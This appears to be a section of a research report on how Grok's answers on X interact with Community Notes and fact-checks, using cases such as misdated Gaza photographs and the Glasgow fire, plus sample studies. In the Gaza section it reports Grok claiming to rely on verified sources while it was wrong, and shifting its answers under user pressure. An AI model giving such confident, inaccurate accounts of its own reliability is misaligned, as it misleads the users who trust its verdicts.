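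A library could fairly easily measure how often researchers accept or dispute its corrections. Falls told Vergano that the Library of Virginia will ask researchers to disclose when a source came from AI, which would identify many of the relevant requests. After reporting that they had found nothing, staff would need to record whether the researcher accepted this, asked for another search, argued or didn't reply. A lack of reply would be the hardest response to interpret, because the researcher may have accepted the answer or gone back to the chatbot.

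## Grok's errors and rival fact-checks on X

Researchers can see some reactions to corrections on the social network X because they are public. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag the chatbot Grok in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok's answer appears in the same thread as other people's objections. The post may also carry a Community Note, in which volunteers correct it or add context. X displays a note only after volunteers who tend to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful.

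In the best-known disputes, someone posted a genuine photograph, Grok wrongly said it came from another time and place, and people repeated Grok's answer as a correction.

### Photographs from Gaza

In the summer of 2025, Grok misidentified at least three news photographs of hungry children in Gaza.

| Child | Photographer | Date taken | Grok's false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two | Jehad Alshrafi, Associated Press (AP) | 23 July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 |
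| A girl pleading for food | Abdel Kareem Hana, AP | 26 July 2025 | Iraq, 2014 |
| Mariam Dawwas, aged nine | Omar al-Qattaa, Agence France-Presse (AFP) | 2 August 2025 | Yemen, 2018 |

US senator Bernie Sanders posted photographs of Yazan to rebut Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's claim that nobody in Gaza was starving. When a user asked what year the images were from, Grok placed them in a Yemeni hospital in 2016. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), many users then posted this answer in reply to Sanders. Atkinson (2025) reported in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* that it also spread to Facebook. AP's picture library names Yazan and the refugee camp in Gaza City where Alshrafi photographed him.

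Grok also misidentified an AFP photograph from July as one from Yemen in 2016, and users accused the French newspaper *Libération*, which had published it, of manipulation. The photograph may have been another picture of Yazan, since Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* credits al-Qattaa with a picture of him taken on 23 July.

Grok identified the girl pleading for food as a member of the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State in August 2014, giving the date as 10 August in one answer and 11 August in another. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, reports that Grok changed its answer when users objected. At 2.59 am on 28 July, it said that the photograph was genuine and gave Hana's name and the correct date. At 9.18 am the next day, it again said that the girl was a Yazidi in Iraq. Someone who saw only the later answer could have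 believed that Grok had checked the objections and rejected them.

Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French lawmaker, posted the photograph of Mariam. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and users accused Caron of spreading disinformation. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) corrected the claim for AFP, which had spoken to Mariam's mother. When challenged, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually admitted the mistake, then repeated it the next day in reply to other questions.

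Louis de Diesbach, who researches the ethics of technology, told AFP that explaining an error to a chatbot doesn't change its training data, so it may make the same error again. Asking a second chatbot would not necessarily have helped either. When AFP showed the photograph of Mariam to Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral AI, it also said the photograph was from Yemen.

### Errors in Glasgow and Boston

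Grok was still making similar mistakes in March 2026, when a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Someone posted a video of the fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and Grok agreed with the caption. When another user asked whether a photograph of the fire was real, Grok repeatedly said it was AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the video to footage used by the BBC and traced the photograph to a street near the station. Grok later apologized for misidentifying the video. Full Fact did not report whether users who had relied on Grok's answers changed their minds.

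Grok had contradicted accurate captions in the Gaza case but accepted a false one in the Glasgow case, so a user couldn't correct for its errors by assuming it was always too sceptical or always too trusting.

In another case, Grok's error seems to have begun with a supposed correction. In October 2025, Grok repeatedly told users that MSNBC's genuine footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. BBC Verify, quoted by The Alaska Current (2025), reported that Grok had apparently taken the claim from a proposed Community Note, which an experimental AI contributor had written and volunteers had not approved. Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, reproduced a screenshot of the note circulating on X, labelled as needing ratings. People shared the screenshot alongside Grok's answer, so readers saw two apparent confirmations that probably had the same source.

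### What the large samples cover

Two research teams have measured how often Grok and Community Notes deal with the same posts. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) collected a random sample of Grok's replies from March to May 2025, searching minute by minute to get around X's limit on search results. They kept the 169,137 replies for which they could retrieve the user's request. The requests concerned 69,157 posts and included jokes and prompts for pictures as well as questions of fact.

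Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked only for requests to verify something. They took a random 10% of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained "is this true", "is this correct" or a request to fact-check the post. They dropped posts that were no longer online and posts that were themselves replies, because Community Notes rarely cover replies. They matched the remaining 29,294 posts with X's public record of notes.

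| | Bobek and colleagues, all requests | Bobek and colleagues, verification requests | Wack and Warren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with any note, displayed or not | 4.9% | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Posts with a displayed note | – | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Displayed notes that appeared after the first request to Grok | 85.7% | – | 94.3% |

In Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% of the posts had no note of any kind. Many of them may not have needed one. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true, and X's rules don't allow the display of notes confirming that a post is accurate. But only 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false had a displayed note.

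Wack and Warren recovered 30,390 answers from Grok and found displayed notes on 968 posts, or about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. However, some posts drew many questions, while a single note serves everyone who sees the post. Grok answered on 24,439 posts, about 25 for every one with a displayed note. Both ratios favour Grok because the researchers started with posts that people had asked it about, and a sample that started with notes could look very different.

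Most of Grok's answers also reach few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median answer had 44 views. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, examined 41,735 exchanges from August to November 2025 and found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. The Gaza answers were unusual because people copied them into other threads and onto other platforms.

Grok's main advantage is speed. Its median response time in Wack and Warren's sample was 59 seconds, whereas the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. But Grok's answers often give readers little to check. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence.

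In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. The fact-checkers' disagreements suggest that many of these posts were hard to judge, unlike the Gaza photographs, whose origins were on record.

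Grok may also be reducing the supply of notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that projected how many notes volunteers would have written without Grok, based on the three months before its launch. In the three months after the launch, volunteers wrote fewer notes than projected, and requests for notes and ratings also fell short. Because the projection used only three months of data, something else could have caused the shortfall.

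### When Grok and a note disagree

Open contradictions between Grok and a displayed note are rare. Wack and Warren found displayed notes on 152 posts that Grok had judged true. According to an AI classifier, 98 of the 171 notes on these posts called the post's central claim false. The others mostly added context or objected to how the post presented a fact. Direct conflicts therefore involved at most 98, or about 0.5%, of the 19,042 posts that Grok had judged true or false.

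Disagreements in the other direction may be more common, but the public can't see them. Volunteers wrote 1,037 notes defending posts that Grok had judged false, and X displayed none of them. Some of these notes were presumably wrong, but the rule that kept them hidden would also have prevented X from displaying a note under Sanders's post confirming that the photographs came from Gaza. Volunteers could have written notes on the replies that repeated Grok's error, but X almost never displays notes on replies. Wack and Warren found one displayed note among 5,384 replies that users had asked about.

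None of these studies tracked what users did after seeing Grok and a note or fact-check disagree. There is some indirect evidence about replies, deletions and sharing:

- **Replies.** Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that users had written themselves with 50 that invoked Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the users' own corrections and none of those that invoked Grok. Some of the latter only asked Grok whether the claim was true, which is less confrontational than calling it false. The study also didn't measure whether anyone accepted the correction.
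- **Deletions.** When Mei and colleagues looked again after 48 hours, they could no longer retrieve 15% of Grok's replies. In most of the cases they checked, the user's request had disappeared too. Some users may have been hiding an answer they disliked, but the researchers didn't compare welcome and unwelcome answers. In the Boston case, Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, noted that Senator Cruz's false post was no longer available after they published their fact-check. He hadn't explained why, and they don't mention Grok.
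- **Sharing.** Wack and Warren cite research by Slaughter and colleagues showing that displayed notes reduce later engagement with false posts on average. The finding doesn't show whether a note works as well when Grok has contradicted it.

Wack and Warren excluded deleted posts, so their sample is poorly suited to finding people who accepted a correction. If someone deleted a false claim because of a note, that post would be excluded. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts in their original sample were deleted, private or otherwise unavailable.

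There is better evidence of how Grok itself responds to notes. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined its answers about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Before a note appeared, 31% of the answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok then cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although it still sometimes called the footage real. A note can therefore influence people who never read it by changing what Grok tells them.

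### Why people cite Grok against a correction

People who repeated Grok's answers about Gaza may have trusted Grok, never seen a correction, or liked the answers for political reasons. These explanations can overlap, since someone who doubts reports of hunger in Gaza may both like Grok's answer and sincerely believe it.

Because of the timing, many people probably hadn't seen a correction when they first cited Grok. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reviews research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one. DW published its check of the first two Gaza photographs on 1 August, days after Grok's answers had begun to spread. Grok's own admission of 28 July was probably also easy to miss, since few people see a typical reply. But timing can't explain why someone would keep citing Grok after another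 user had shown them the AP's record.

Trust in Grok also has some effect on how users respond. Renault and colleagues found, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, that fact-checks by AI systems improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. This adds to the evidence from the headline experiments described earlier that people sometimes believe an AI's verdict. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, and not to those from Perplexity, another AI system. A general belief that machines are objective would apply to both systems, so opinions of Grok in particular must matter too.

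There is fairly good evidence that some people use Grok to win arguments. Mei and colleagues classified 18.9% of exchanges as attempts to support the user's own argument. They also assigned each exchange a single role, and Grok was the user's advocate in 19.4% of exchanges overall and about 31% among users whose profiles suggested an interest in political conflict or conservative patriotism. In the Gaza cases, DW found people using Grok's answers to play down the hunger crisis, and Eurovision News Spotlight reported that pro-Israel accounts had spread false claims about the photographs.

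Because Grok's answers are inconsistent, users can easily quote only the ones they like. If each answer about the airport video had an independent 31% chance of confirming it, someone who asked three times would have had a 67% chance of seeing it confirmed at least once. Users asked Grok about that video 353 times in public, so anyone who wanted a particular verdict could probably have copied it without asking. A screenshot of one answer therefore doesn't show that the person sharing it trusts Grok, or even that they asked a sincere question. Wack and Warren's classifier labeled 24.4% of the requests in their sample as rhetorical or not really questions.

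How people behave after Grok changes its answer would help separate these explanations. Someone who trusts Grok should reconsider on learning that it has admitted a mistake, and should also accept verdicts that go against their own side. Someone who only wants support for their side of an argument would be more likely to ignore the admission and reject unfavourable verdicts. Someone who hadn't seen a correction should reconsider once they see one.

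Researchers could partly test this by using X's public posts to follow the same users across several disputes. The posts show what people wrote and when, but not what they read, so a user who stays silent after a correction may have rejected it or never seen it. The clearest evidence of political motive would come from users who acknowledged that Grok had withdrawn a claim but kept citing its original answer. The reports on the Gaza photographs include no count of such users and no information on whether any of Caron's accusers apologized.
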